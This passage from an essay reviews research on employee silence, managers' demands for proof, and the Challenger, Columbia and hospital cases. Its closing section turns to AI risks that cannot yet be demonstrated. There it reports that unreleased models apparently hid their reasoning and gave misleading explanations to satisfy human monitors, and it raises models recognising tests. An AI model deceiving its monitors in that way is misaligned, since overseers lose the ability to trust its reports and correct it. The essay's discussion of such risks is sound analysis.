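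Research on silence more widely has similar problems. Lainidi, Kheddache Jendeby and colleagues (2023), in *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare*, examined 76 quantitative studies with 122,009 participants in total. They found many different measures, no common theory, and heavy reliance on surveys in which people described their own behaviour at one point in time. They also concluded that researchers need to find out whether what leads staff to speak up about safety differs from what leads them to speak up in general. The same question applies to any use of the implicit voice questionnaire to study speaking up about dangers.

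Zhang and Haselhuhn (2026), in *Implicit theories of leadership malleability*, report four studies of a related belief, that a leader's characteristics can change. People who believed this were more willing to speak up because they thought speaking up was more likely to have an effect. The link was stronger for suggestions than for warnings. Zhang and Haselhuhn did not test the data rule or the other four beliefs, but their finding gives some reason to expect that these also affect suggestions and warnings to different degrees.

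### Personal habit or team culture

Glassenberg found that people in the same team did not hold especially similar beliefs. He concluded that the workplace has little effect on these beliefs and that researchers should study them at the individual level. In his first study, he also tried to make participants angry or afraid, and their beliefs stayed generally the same. Settled convictions would explain this, although weak prompts would have produced the same result.

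Knoll and colleagues found the opposite in Portugal. They calculated an intraclass correlation, the share of the differences between people that lies between groups:

ICC(1) = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups).

The result was 0.23 for teams and 0.20 for organisations, where 0 would mean that members are no more alike than strangers and 1 that they are identical. The two figures probably reflect some of the same differences, since every team belongs to one of the organisations. Team membership is clearly related to what people believe, but more than three-quarters of the variation, including any measurement error, is between people on the same team. The dispute is over whether the part teammates share is about a quarter or close to nothing.

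Several things could explain the disagreement. Glassenberg studied four organisations, while Knoll and colleagues studied 67 in a range of industries, so differences between workplaces were more likely to appear in the Portuguese data. Time may also matter, since the Portuguese employees had spent almost five years in their workgroups on average. Brykman and Maerz (2023) studied newly formed teams in *How Leaders Inspire Voice*. They think that members' beliefs could converge through shared experience but would not have done so in new or short-lived teams. They add that people may learn that it is safe to speak in one team without changing what they believe about bosses in general.

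Members of the Portuguese teams may also have been alike without having influenced one another. Knoll and colleagues acknowledge that a manager may choose similar people, that similar people may be drawn to the same employer, and that those who don't fit may leave. Their survey can't separate these possibilities from shared learning.

The evidence that managers influence the beliefs is modest. Members of teams that rated their manager one point more open scored 0.21 points lower on the beliefs, while the general climate for voice in the organisation made no significant difference. Openness was related to silence mostly in other ways, since adding the beliefs to the model reduced its coefficient only from −0.75 to −0.69 for resigned silence and from −0.49 to −0.40 for fearful silence. A team whose manager seems open may therefore be quiet or talkative for reasons that have little to do with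 implicit theories, such as whether he acts on what he hears.

The dispute matters because the remedies differ. If the researcher's reluctance is a habit she brought with her, moving her to a team with a more approachable head may change little at first, and the company would have to help her notice and test the habit. If the reluctance belongs to the team, training her alone would return her to colleagues who still take the same rule for granted. Knoll and colleagues lean towards the second view and recommend that whole teams examine their assumptions together. They expect change to be slow and to depend on managers repeatedly and visibly acting against the old belief.

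A study of people who change teams could help to settle whether these beliefs are personal or local to a team. If they are personal, they should stay much the same after the move. If they are local, newcomers' answers should drift towards those of their new colleagues, and the drift should be larger for people whose new team differs more from their old one.

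## How do managers respond to concerns raised without proof or in public?

Research suggests that employees who hold implicit voice theories often read their managers correctly. Managers tend to think less of people who challenge existing practice, they want a solution to come with a problem, and they prefer to hear criticism in private. But they seem less strict about proof than the data rule implies, and none of the studies below tests how they react to warnings about rare and catastrophic harm.

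Fear of speaking up is common. UT Austin's *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (2009) cites a study by Kathleen Ryan and Daniel Oestreich in which 70 percent of 260 people had hesitated to raise problems or suggest improvements because they feared repercussions. Detert found that only 51 percent of employees at one Fortune 100 company felt safe speaking up most of the time. Neither figure shows whether the fear is justified. Ethan Burris, a UT Austin management researcher who works with Detert, examined how people judge those who speak up and concluded that the fearful employees were not just paranoid.

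### Challenging and supportive voice

Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, separated challenging voice, which aims to change accepted policies or practices, from supportive voice, which defends them. This differs from the distinction between warnings and suggestions, since a proposal for a better shift schedule is a suggestion but still challenges the present schedule. The Institute for PR's *Upward Communication*, a summary of the paper for communications professionals, describes one field study and two experiments.

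| Setting | Participants | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 281 store managers and their supervisors | Burris compared the kind of voice people used with their performance evaluations | Challengers more often had poor evaluations, and supporters had better ones |
| Reading experiment | 45 MBA students, executive MBA students and working professionals, acting as managers | Participants read about an employee who challenged or supported existing practice | They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a worse performer, and were less willing to adopt the idea |
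| Team exercise | 51 teams of four undergraduates | Teams planned supplies for a new music department in a small bookstore chain | More challenging voice went with lower evaluations and less support for the speaker's ideas |

By itself, the restaurant result could mean that weak performers complain more. The reading experiment makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation, because its participants had no history with the employee and judged only what they read. The reading experiment, with 45 participants, and the student exercise are modest evidence, and neither put anyone's real career at stake, but their results are consistent with the restaurant result.

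Burris compared challengers with supporters, but an employee who doubts a plan seldom wants to defend it. She is choosing between challenging it and saying nothing. Silence may also hurt her, since a manager can come to see a quiet person as passive, and Burris's comparison doesn't show whether silence or a challenge would hurt her more.

Other research links speaking up in general to higher performance ratings. *The Agency to Implement Voice* (Burris, McClean and colleagues, 2022) cites a meta-analysis by Thomas and colleagues that found a corrected correlation of 0.59 between voice and subjective performance ratings, which means the two share about a third of their variance. The correlation with objective performance was only 0.09, which was not significant and came from very few studies. Managers may therefore rate people more highly for speaking up, beyond any difference in their output,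 or they may remember people they already think highly of as speaking up more.

The kind of voice probably explains much of the conflict among these findings. *Managers' Perceptions of Employee Voice* (Stumpf, 2023) describes a 2017 meta-analysis by Chamberlin and colleagues in which suggestions were associated with better performance evaluations and warnings with worse ones. It also cites a 2001 study by Seibert, Kraimer and Crant, which found that employees who spoke up more had slower salary progression and fewer promotions. The belief that speaking up harms careers is therefore too broad, but the narrower belief that warnings and challenges lower a person's standing fits most of the findings. The narrower belief applies to the researcher's doubt about the new model, which is both a warning and a challenge.

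### "Bring me solutions"

Stumpf interviewed 22 German managers from 20 organisations in 2021, for about 35 minutes each. The managers recalled occasions when a subordinate had suggested an improvement or pointed out a problem, and explained why they had or had not valued it. When discussing problems, most of them talked first about whether the employee had brought a solution. A team leader at an engineering company objected to colleagues who only complain that things are bad, and expected them "always to have a solution ready". This expectation is the managers' version of one half of the data rule, that employees need a solution before they speak up.

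Experiments support what the managers said. Whiting, Maynes and Podsakoff (2012) ran three laboratory studies in which people rated the performance of an employee who had spoken up. The researchers varied whether the employee recommended a solution, the employee's expertise and trustworthiness, how positively the message was framed, when it came, and whether the organisation's norm was to speak up or keep quiet. Stumpf reports that in these studies, solutions, experience and early timing all counted in the speaker's favour.

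Most of the effects in those experiments were indirect and depended on whether raters liked the speaker, thought she meant to help and saw the remark as constructive. Offering a solution therefore seems to help partly because of what it suggests about the speaker. Stumpf argues similarly that preparation can signal that an employee has put real effort into an idea. If so, someone without a solution might show good intentions in another way, such as by offering to do the checking herself. Two managers in Stumpf's study said they valued employees who took personal responsibility when reporting a problem.

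Managers also like to hear about problems early, which can conflict with the demand for a solution. The researcher would have to choose between raising a concern early without a solution and raising it with one long after the launch.

Managers have good reasons to ask for evidence. A team leader at an insurer wanted to know whether a reported fault was an operating error, which the employee could have ruled out beforehand. Another said that if a proposal needs a lot of IT capacity and staff, she must expect a large effect before she will take it on. The managers decided whether to back an idea mainly by its feasibility and benefit, and both are hard to judge from a bare complaint.

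The number of ideas employees submit also matters. UT Austin reports that Dell employees had submitted more than 4,800 ideas through an internal website, and the company used about 150 of them, or 3 percent. The rest were not necessarily bad, but people at Dell still had to spend time on them.

### How much proof managers want

A manager who wants a solution does not necessarily want data. Kyle Brykman and Jana Raver's *To speak up effectively or often?* (2021) defines voice quality as the value that recipients see in a message, judged by its rationale, feasibility, novelty and focus on the organisation. It argues that high-quality voice earns better performance and promotion ratings however often a person speaks, because it shows ability, commitment and a wish to help. According to *Make your voice count*, an AB magazine article for accountants, managers tended to rate people with helpful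 comments as readier for promotion than people who just spoke a lot.

The magazine describes a rationale as "evidence or logic", so the researcher's theory about the model's training counts as one even though she has no figures. Her concern is also new to the meeting, and it is about the company's product rather than her own interests. Feasibility depends on what she asks for. Keeping closer records of the first customers' use would be more feasible than holding the launch. She could do fairly well on these criteria without measurements, which suggests that managers are less strict than the data rule implies. But an overall rating of quality cannot show whether a good argument earns as much credit as good data.

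Brykman and Raver also expected quality to matter more as people speak more often, so that frequent speakers with weak contributions would get the worst evaluations. Some managers in Stumpf's study described reacting this way. A senior manager in consulting expected less of a new proposal from someone whose earlier ones had come to nothing. A department head in education said her view of an employee who constantly brings problems differs from her view of one who comes for the first time.

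One of the 22 managers, who runs a department at a service company, worried about setting the bar too high. He said that if he demanded a ten-page presentation with every improvement, employees would give up on the idea, and that they could come to him at any time, by any channel. He was flexible about form but asked for a good deal on substance, including clear value for the end user and employees who had prepared for questions. When Stumpf asked what he looks for when someone reports a problem, he talked about whether he could endorse a proposal.

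Stumpf found that managers did not clearly separate valuing a contribution from backing it, and cites a 2018 study by Urbach and Fay in which the two had a correlation of 0.85. If managers combine these judgements, they will expect as much evidence from an employee who mentions a concern as from one who asks them to act on it. However, the interviews concerned everyday proposals, where the difference between these two requests matters less. The same managers might treat them differently if an employee asked only for a few minutes of attention.

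### Who can speak without proof

Managers react better to employees they regard as expert, credible or high in status, according to a research summary in *The Bridge Connecting Science and Practice*, a publication of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. Stumpf draws on persuasion research to argue that managers have more information than they can process, so they tend to trust an expert's conclusion and pay less attention to the argument for it.

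Credibility can therefore partly replace evidence. A project head who would ask the researcher for numbers might assign two people to look into her doubt if a respected senior scientist raised it in the same words. So the data rule probably describes how managers treat junior staff more accurately than how they treat senior staff. Credibility may also depend on things unrelated to expertise, since Stumpf cites early evidence that members of an ethnic minority get less credit for speaking up.

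According to the SIOP summary, managers are more likely to endorse an idea when it is raised with respect, friendliness, empathy and humble language. The evidence on strong emotion is mixed. A team leader at a bank told Stumpf that she takes a problem more seriously when an employee is frustrated or sad about it. Stumpf contrasts such answers with Grant's 2013 finding that managers prefer employees who keep their emotions under control.

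### In front of other people

Stumpf reports that Isaakyan and colleagues (2021) found managers more favourable to voice in private than in public. They attributed this to the threat that public criticism poses to a manager's image as someone who keeps things running smoothly. Managers may not feel that threat when reading about an invented employee, so the researchers studied managers' existing relationships with their own employees. The result suggests that the rule against challenging a manager in public is a fair reading of managers on average.

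Stumpf thinks the German interviews contradict this, because managers said they gave more weight to ideas with group support. One chief technology officer said he would not stand alone against an idea that everyone else favoured. But an idea can have group support without being raised in public. A manager may be glad to hear privately from one employee that four colleagues share her view, although he would have disliked hearing it from all five in a meeting. Stumpf also suggests that managers may have forgotten such threats to their image or preferred not to admit to them.

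It is less clear whether a good relationship protects the speaker. Stumpf cites a 2018 study by Huang and colleagues, in which managers could see warnings as positively as suggestions if they were on good terms with the employee and the warnings were infrequent. Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee manager relationships* reports a different result. Contrary to their expectations, the researcher Hurst and her colleagues found that employees with strong relationships did not raise challenging messages more often, and that leaders were not more receptive to them.

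### What the organisation loses

A rule about when to speak up can be right on average about the speaker's reputation and still keep information from the organisation. *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) examined unit performance, using data collected over time from 801 employees and their managers in 93 units of nine North American credit unions. Units performed better when more voice reached the unit's own leader, whether from the leader's subordinates or from people elsewhere. They performed worse when more of it went to coworkers, who had little power to change anything.

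The time lag makes the results more convincing than a single survey would be, but a unit with lasting problems may also give its members more to complain about to one another. Detert and colleagues measured improvement-oriented voice in general, so welcome suggestions may account for much of the benefit. Burris's restaurant study links challenging voice to worse evaluations of the speaker, and the credit union study links voice directed at leaders to better unit results, but neither measured both outcomes for the same remark.

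On this evidence, the rule against challenging a manager in public probably harms an organisation less than the rule against speaking up without data, because a concern raised in private still reaches the person with the power to act. An employee who waits for data tells the manager nothing in the meantime but may well tell colleagues, and in the credit unions that kind of talk was associated with worse performance.

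### Rare and catastrophic harm

These studies mostly covered ordinary problems in restaurants, shops, banks and offices, where a manager could usually picture what would go wrong and what a fix would be worth. Whiting and colleagues varied whether the speaker recommended a solution, which is different from raising a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. Raters may have faulted an employee who seemed not to have bothered looking for a solution, and they might excuse one who explained that none exists yet. If so, managers would treat a researcher who raises a speculative AI risk better than the experiments suggest.

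A 2017 study by Burris, Rockmann and Kimmons, which Stumpf cites, found that managers were more likely to endorse ideas that were important, took few resources and depended little on other parts of the organisation. A request to stop a launch because of a possible disaster would be important, but it would take many resources and involve nearly every team. A request for two colleagues to spend a week checking would take fewer resources and involve fewer teams. This is a guess from everyday cases, and the fear of a catastrophe might lead a manager to ignore the resources needed, or to dismiss the whole subject as far-fetched.

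Raising unlikely risks can also hurt an employee's reputation. Suppose she warns of ten unrelated dangers over several years, each with a 2 percent chance of happening. The chance that none happens is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. All ten may have deserved a hearing, especially if the harm would have been severe. But a manager who judges her by how many of her warnings came true will most likely find that none did, and her record will look the same as that of someone who invents dangers.

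## What happened in spaceflight and hospitals when concerns could not be proved?

Before each of the space shuttle's two fatal accidents, engineers spoke up about a danger they could not prove, and managers went ahead. Hospital staff with vague worries about safety have often not told a manager. A demand for evidence can therefore keep people quiet, and it can also give managers a reason to set aside the concerns people do raise. Implicit voice theories can explain only why people keep quiet.

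People who retell accidents tend to confuse three failures. An employee may withhold a concern. She may voice it weakly, for example by asking a question when she means to object, or by leaving out how worried she is. Or she may state it clearly to someone who dismisses it. Withholding a concern is silence, and so is voicing it weakly if the speaker knowingly keeps part of it back. When a manager has heard an engineer's argument and rejected it, the failure isn't silence, and training the engineer to speak up won't help.

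### Ambiguous threats

In *Facing ambiguous threats*, Roberto, Bohmer and Edmondson (2006) call a sign an ambiguous threat if it may or may not signal a coming catastrophe. Their main case is the space shuttle Columbia accident. Harvard Medical School's *Safety First*, an account of a workshop Edmondson led on the accident, contrasts an ambiguous threat with an obvious, immediate risk.

In many ambiguous threats, something has already happened, such as an odd test result or a knock on a wing, and people disagree about what it means, so these threats are not speculative risks. A check might settle the matter in hours. Roberto and colleagues also cite the drug company Merck, which played down early, unclear data linking its painkiller Vioxx to cardiovascular harm. Further data could resolve whether the drug caused that harm.

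They advise companies to investigate such signs quickly and not to punish people when a threat proves harmless. Some hospitals do this for cardiac arrest. A nurse who sees one of a list of early warning signs can call a team of critical care nurses and respiratory therapists without having to show that the patient is in danger. The team quickly decides whether the sign matters.

Lack of proof is only one possible reason for silence about these threats. Park and Tangirala (2025), in *Why Employees Stay Silent When They See Warning Signs of a Problem*, attribute it to mental overload and to a habit of leaving decisions to leaders. IIM Bangalore's *Unnoticed Problems and Overlooked Opportunities* likewise describes research that attributes the silence to what employees pay attention to. People who think their managers are competent and caring may watch less closely for trouble. Some employees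 who seem to be withholding concerns may therefore not have noticed a problem.

### The night before the Challenger launch

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a back-up, sealed each joint. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reprints testimony from NASA and Thiokol about the argument over these rings.

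The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida could fall to about 18°F overnight. Another forecast put it at about 26°F at launch time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight, in January 1985, had been at 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer on Thiokol's seal task force, had inspected the boosters from that flight. In *Telecon Meeting*, he writes that the memory of it drove him, because a great deal of hot gas had blown past the seals.

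Boisjoly feared that cold would make the primary ring seal too late. When a booster ignites, pressure pushes the ring into the gap it has to seal, while the metal parts of the joint begin to move apart. Bench tests showed that the ring could keep contact with the metal for the first 170 milliseconds. Between 170 and 330 milliseconds, a good seal was much less likely. Cold would harden the rubber and thicken the grease, so the ring would move more slowly. Boisjoly compared it to shoving a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack. If the primary ring sealed too late, the back-up might not seal either.

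Boisjoly had a mechanism and some physical evidence. In the boosters from January 1985, soot had blackened the grease between the rings over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. At the main teleconference that evening, someone asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. He and his colleague Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get data on the rings' resilience. Someone else pointed out that gas had also blown past a seal in a booster launched at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder January flight had leaked much more. When people asked again for data, he had none beyond what was already on the charts.

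Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, nevertheless recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, thought the data did not support the limit. He testified that NASA had flown 24 times without a rule on joint temperature, and that if Thiokol made one up on the eve of launch, the shuttle might have to wait until April. Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice-president for the boosters, then asked for five minutes to talk privately.

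The private discussion lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in Utah, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint again and Boisjoly brought out his photographs, but both stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers concluded that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the back-up would seal if the primary did not. Kilminster returned to the line, and Thiokol acknowledged that its data were inconclusive and recommended launch.

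### How the burden of proof moved

Because the data were inconclusive, the decision depended on who had to prove their case. Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. Lund testified that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he and his colleagues could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. He said he did not notice the reversal until several days later, though Boisjoly had felt it during the meeting.

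Nobody could have met that standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals had held, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. The boosters had six joints of this kind. Suppose, for illustration, that each independently had a one-in-six chance of failing in that cold. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67 percent. An engineer who knew these odds exactly still couldn't have proved that the launch would end in disaster, but no sensible manager would have launched.

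Boisjoly and Thompson stated their concern and the managers dismissed it, but other parts of the evening look more like weak voice or silence. In an earlier call, at 5.45, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood of Marshall heard this as a recommendation to delay, while his superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions to look into. Reinartz decided not to tell the shuttle programme's senior managers.

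After Kilminster read out the new recommendation, Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody answered. Boisjoly testified that he had had his say and that managers had a right to decide. Objecting then would have meant contradicting his own vice-president in front of the customer. The rule against bypassing the boss forbids something very close to this, though he did not give it as his reason. About ten engineers had taken part in the private discussion, and he recalled that only he and Thompson had kept arguing. Only managers had spoken in favour of launching.

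The lack of an answer affected what others believed. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard the next morning that Thiokol and Marshall had settled the matter by agreement. He later said he would have objected if he had known that almost all the Thiokol engineers opposed the launch.

Some information went no further because the people who had it saw no problem. Mulloy phoned the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, late that evening about the weather at sea, where ships were waiting to recover the boosters. He didn't mention the O-rings because he thought his level of management had resolved the issue. The crew inspecting the launch pad for ice the next morning measured about 8°F near the base of the right-hand booster. They didn't report it, and one of them confirmed at a Rogers Commission hearing that the launch rules set no limits for booster temperatures. Neither Mulloy nor the ice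 crew knowingly withheld a concern, so neither case is silence in the strict sense.

### Why the engineers' case looked weak

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), gives as much weight to engineering norms as to pressure. Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall analysed O-ring damage on one flight after another and judged the risk acceptable each time, until damage the design had never allowed for came to seem normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

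The commission's findings fit this account. It concluded that managers came to accept problems with the seal "as unavoidable and an acceptable flight risk" (Los Angeles Times, 1986). NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches because of the O-rings in July 1985, but Mulloy waived it for six consecutive flights. Booster project staff did not class the erosion as an anomaly, so the system that tracked anomalies from flight to flight did not pick it up.

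Vaughan argues that the people who asked Boisjoly for numbers were applying a standard that he and his colleagues shared. Engineers at flight reviews expected quantitative arguments and gave much less weight to impressions, even those from inspecting the hardware. Boisjoly's first chart, reused unchanged from an earlier presentation, also gave Thiokol's reasons for continuing to fly. This supports the Portuguese survey's suggestion that the data rule may be closer to a norm of good work than to a fear of bosses.

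The engineers might also have made a better case with the data they had. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts the statistician Edward Tufte's argument that the decision would probably have been different if the engineers had shown how all the O-rings had performed. Thiokol's charts gave a history of erosion and of gas getting past the seals. The engineers needed to show whether warm launches usually escaped damage, which a list of damaged boosters cannot do. If Tufte is right, the demand for data was not foolish, and the engineers already had some of the evidence to meet it. But they had only a few hours to prepare, and the people asking for better data did not offer them more time to find it.

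### Columbia and the missing photographs

Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) asked why managers had decided a piece of foam was no threat "despite the concerns of their engineers". Sally Ride, who served on both investigations, said the case had "echoes" of Challenger.

A NASA case study (2011), based on the board's report, describes how a piece of insulating foam 21 to 27 inches long came off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the underside of Columbia's left wing at more than 400 miles per hour. Film analysts spotted the strike the next day. They had never seen such a large piece hit the shuttle so late in its ascent, and no camera had caught a clear view of the impact. Columbia spent about two more weeks in orbit and broke up on its return on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board.

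The engineers asked only for pictures of the wing in orbit, which military cameras could have taken. Spaceflight Now's copy of the board's account reports three separate requests from NASA engineers or managers, and at least eight missed opportunities that might have led to the discovery of the damage.

One request got as far as the Defense Department. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked other managers whether anyone had a requirement for the pictures. She found nobody who did, and NASA withdrew the request. The board saw that the engineers were in an impossible position, because they needed pictures to assess the damage but first had to show that the damage was serious enough to justify them. As with Challenger, they had to prove that the situation was unsafe, when the usual requirement was to prove that it was safe.

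Managers had formed a view of the danger before the analysis began. On the day film analysts reported the strike, a manager at United Space Alliance, a shuttle contractor, wrote that the material on the wing's leading edge was extremely resilient to impact. Shuttle managers agreed that there was no safety issue and no need to work through the holiday weekend, but Boeing's analysts worked through it anyway.

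The analysts' number was poor because it came from Crater, a computer model that engineers had calibrated on debris of about three cubic inches. One of the analysts' two estimates of the foam's size was 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as much. A result from so far outside the model's range might satisfy someone who merely wanted data, but an experienced engineer's unease about the strike may have been better evidence.

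An engineer also held back during the Columbia mission. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's thermal protection, asked for outside help in getting images. When he learned that managers would not seek them, he wrote an email calling this the wrong answer and close to irresponsible, but did not send it. He told the board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. He had already voiced the concern, but he did not tell managers how strongly he objected. His reason fits the rule against bypassing the boss and has little to do with the data rule.

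Nobody knows whether the pictures would have saved the crew. The journalist Tim Furniss reports that Hal Gehman, chairman of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, told Congress this and said he thought bureaucracy had kept NASA from accepting a government agency's offer of images. The board judged both managers and engineers "clearly overconfident" and thought they deferred to cumbersome regulations rather than the fundamentals of safety. NASA later adopted formal procedures for dissent, but it had also failed to make a simple check while the argument was still unsettled.

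### Soft intelligence in hospitals

At NASA, engineers had at least told someone about the danger. In everyday hospital work, the subject of *Making soft intelligence hard* (Martin, Aveling and colleagues, 2018), many concerns get no further than a conversation with a colleague. The researchers interviewed 165 people by telephone at three academic hospitals in two countries, including 57 leaders or senior managers and 108 frontline staff such as doctors, nurses and clerks.

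Soft intelligence is what frontline staff know or sense about possible problems that formal measures tend to miss. An earlier paper, *Beyond metrics?* (Martin, McKee and Dixon-Woods, 2015), found that the most promising approaches interpret this knowledge through conversation, without reducing it to data that managers can add up.

Leaders at all three hospitals told interviewers that they wanted to hear concerns, and every hospital had several ways to report them. But the leaders also wanted concerns in a form they could document and verify. A medical director said that when a receptionist is afraid something will go wrong again, the usual response is to agree that it is a concern and tell her to fill out an incident report.

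The leaders had reasons to demand hard evidence. Many concerns were about a named colleague, who deserved a chance to give their side of the story. Leaders also worried about lawsuits, union action and counterclaims of bullying. The demand protects staff as well as managers, because a hospital that disciplined people on a hunch would treat some of them very unfairly.

The lack of proof also kept some worries in hospitals from being reported. Staff felt able to report a wrong dose of medicine, because that is a fact, but they were much less comfortable reporting a suspicion or an impression that they could not turn into a convincing account of an incident. A nurse asked, "what if my assumption was wrong?" A doctor who had never formally raised a concern reasoned that a colleague who seemed at fault might simply not have received an order. One health professional had begun to write down the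 date and time of each thing a colleague did, as evidence. Two trainee doctors who had each noticed that a senior doctor smelled of alcohol discussed it for about three days before they told their programme director.

Some staff feared what would happen if they were believed. One nurse did not want to be responsible for a colleague losing their job. Most research on silence describes fear of retaliation, but she was afraid for someone else. The demand for evidence and the fear of consequences reinforced each other. The hospital would investigate a formal concern and probably act on it, so staff held even a passing remark to the standard of proof they thought an accusation needed. The researcher with doubts about the new model did much the same when she held a comment in a meeting to the standard for stopping a launch.

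Some managers avoided this by listening to worries without promising or threatening to act on them. One physician said informal meetings, such as coffee with the nurses, made difficult conversations easier. But the study relied on volunteers' accounts, which Martin and colleagues could not check against what people did. They also set aside familiar reasons for silence, such as futility and personal risk, because other researchers had covered them. Their interviews therefore show that the demand for evidence can keep people quiet, but not how often it is the main reason.

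Most of the vague worries were about how colleagues behaved, and staff were more willing to report faulty systems and equipment. Dixon-Woods, Aveling and colleagues (2022) used the same 165 interviews in *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out* to examine how people decide whether a worry is worth raising. The decision depended on how certain they were, whether the worry was about a person or a system, whether the behaviour seemed forgivable, and whether people around them had come to accept it. One clinician, for example, first thought his new hospital's procedure for obtaining blood was loose, then got used to it. Dixon-Woods and colleagues link such acceptance to Vaughan's normalisation of deviance.

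They also found that people had more difficulty with hazards that had not yet caused harm than with an obvious injury. Yet the person they quote on this point did speak up, reporting a laboratory result that arrived two days late. The result was normal, but a dangerous one could have been just as late. Another interviewee felt unqualified to judge a procedure they had never done, and so stayed silent while a doctor put a chest drain into a patient in excruciating pain. This interviewee had seen the pain but lacked the expertise to interpret it, so more data might not have helped.

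The late result suggests that a speculative risk may be easier to raise when it concerns a system and blames nobody. An AI researcher's concern that a model recognises when it is being tested is also about a system, but it implies that colleagues missed something, so the hospital findings could mean that she would find it either easier or harder to raise.

Lainidi and colleagues note that inquiries into failures of care have found that hospital managers also often do not act on concerns until a disaster occurs. They cite a meta-analysis showing disappointing results from attempts to get healthcare staff to speak up more. Getting staff to speak up may do little if the listener still wants proof that nobody can supply.

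### Worries that came to nothing

The evidence from spaceflight has a serious weakness. Investigators look back from disasters and find the warnings that were right, but no one investigates delayed launches that would have been safe.

Suppose engineers raise 200 worries they cannot prove, managers ignore them all, and 2 are correct. Each correct worry is followed by an accident and a report. Every ignored worry in the reports was correct, although 99 percent of the 200 were mistaken. If 100 had been correct, there would be more reports, but every ignored worry in them would still be correct. The reports therefore cannot show how often an unproved worry is right, or how often a manager who ignores one makes a mistake.

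Hardy testified that the Challenger teleconference was similar to many earlier discussions of whether a shuttle was ready to fly. Mulloy said that his level of management handled many problems that never reached the programme manager. Before the Columbia accident, foam from the same part of the fuel tank had hit a booster in October 2002, and that shuttle returned safely. These people had seen many worries come to nothing, so their confidence was partly a reasonable inference from experience. It was also partly an error, because a shuttle surviving damage does not prove that the damage is safe.

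Witnesses also testified after the accident, when Lucas had strong reason to say that he would have objected, and Lund to say that he had not noticed the burden of proof shift. Thiokol's charts and its faxed recommendation to launch are better evidence because they date from before the accident. They show that Thiokol's engineers recommended a limit of 53°F because no shuttle had flown with colder O-rings, and that the company dropped the limit within hours without any new tests.

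The objection is therefore stronger against the idea that managers should generally act on unproved warnings than against criticism of how they handled these particular ones. Even if most worries about foam were mistaken, a photograph was a modest request that could have shown whether this one was mistaken too. The objection has more force in the Challenger case. Mulloy had a point that a 53°F limit could ground the shuttle for much of the winter, and NASA could not accept such a limit every time an engineer was uneasy. But the objection hardly applies to Thiokol's first suggestion, a delay of a few hours.

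The hospital interviews largely avoid the hindsight problem, although one of the three hospitals commissioned the research after a serious case of patient harm. Martin and colleagues did not select people because their worries had come true. But they could not find out which of the withheld worries were right, so their study cannot show how much harm the silence caused.

To measure both, an organisation would have to record every concern when someone raises it and follow up the harmless ones as carefully as the others. A hospital with a rapid response team could do this by counting the calls, the patients who turned out to be in danger and the cardiac arrests that happened without a call. According to Roberto and colleagues, such teams have dramatically reduced cardiac arrests at some hospitals. Hospitals where the teams made no difference may be less likely to publicise their results.

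## Which AI risks can an employee not yet demonstrate?

The engineers who worried about Columbia's wing knew which photograph would have helped settle the question. An employee with a concern about an AI model often has no such check available. The harm may require a model more capable than any yet built. The available test may only approximate the real situation, or the model may recognise it as a test. Or the evidence may be held by a team or company the employee cannot reach.

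One concern can face several of these obstacles, and the obstacles change over time. Since 2023, one worry that had seemed theoretical has occurred in a documented incident, while a careful trial provided only weak evidence for another.

### The model does not exist yet

Some concerns are about what future models would do. One researcher told the news site Axios that if companies make models smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Nobody can test that claim now, because companies have not yet made such models.

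People can look for weaker versions of the same behaviour. Axios's sources described unreleased models that had concealed how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. If the sources are right, this is evidence that models sometimes mislead the people overseeing them, which is one step of the argument. It does not show that a smarter model would get away with it.

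A concern about a risk that can't yet be demonstrated is easier to follow up when it names the capability AI still lacks. In September 2026, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI and his co-authors, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that AI could soon speed up its own development, as Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'*. Companies can track how much of their research AI does, and so see this risk growing long before anyone could observe its worst result. A worry about "a much smarter model" gives them nothing specific to track, and a sceptic can fairly complain that it will always be about the next model.

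### The test only stands in for the real situation

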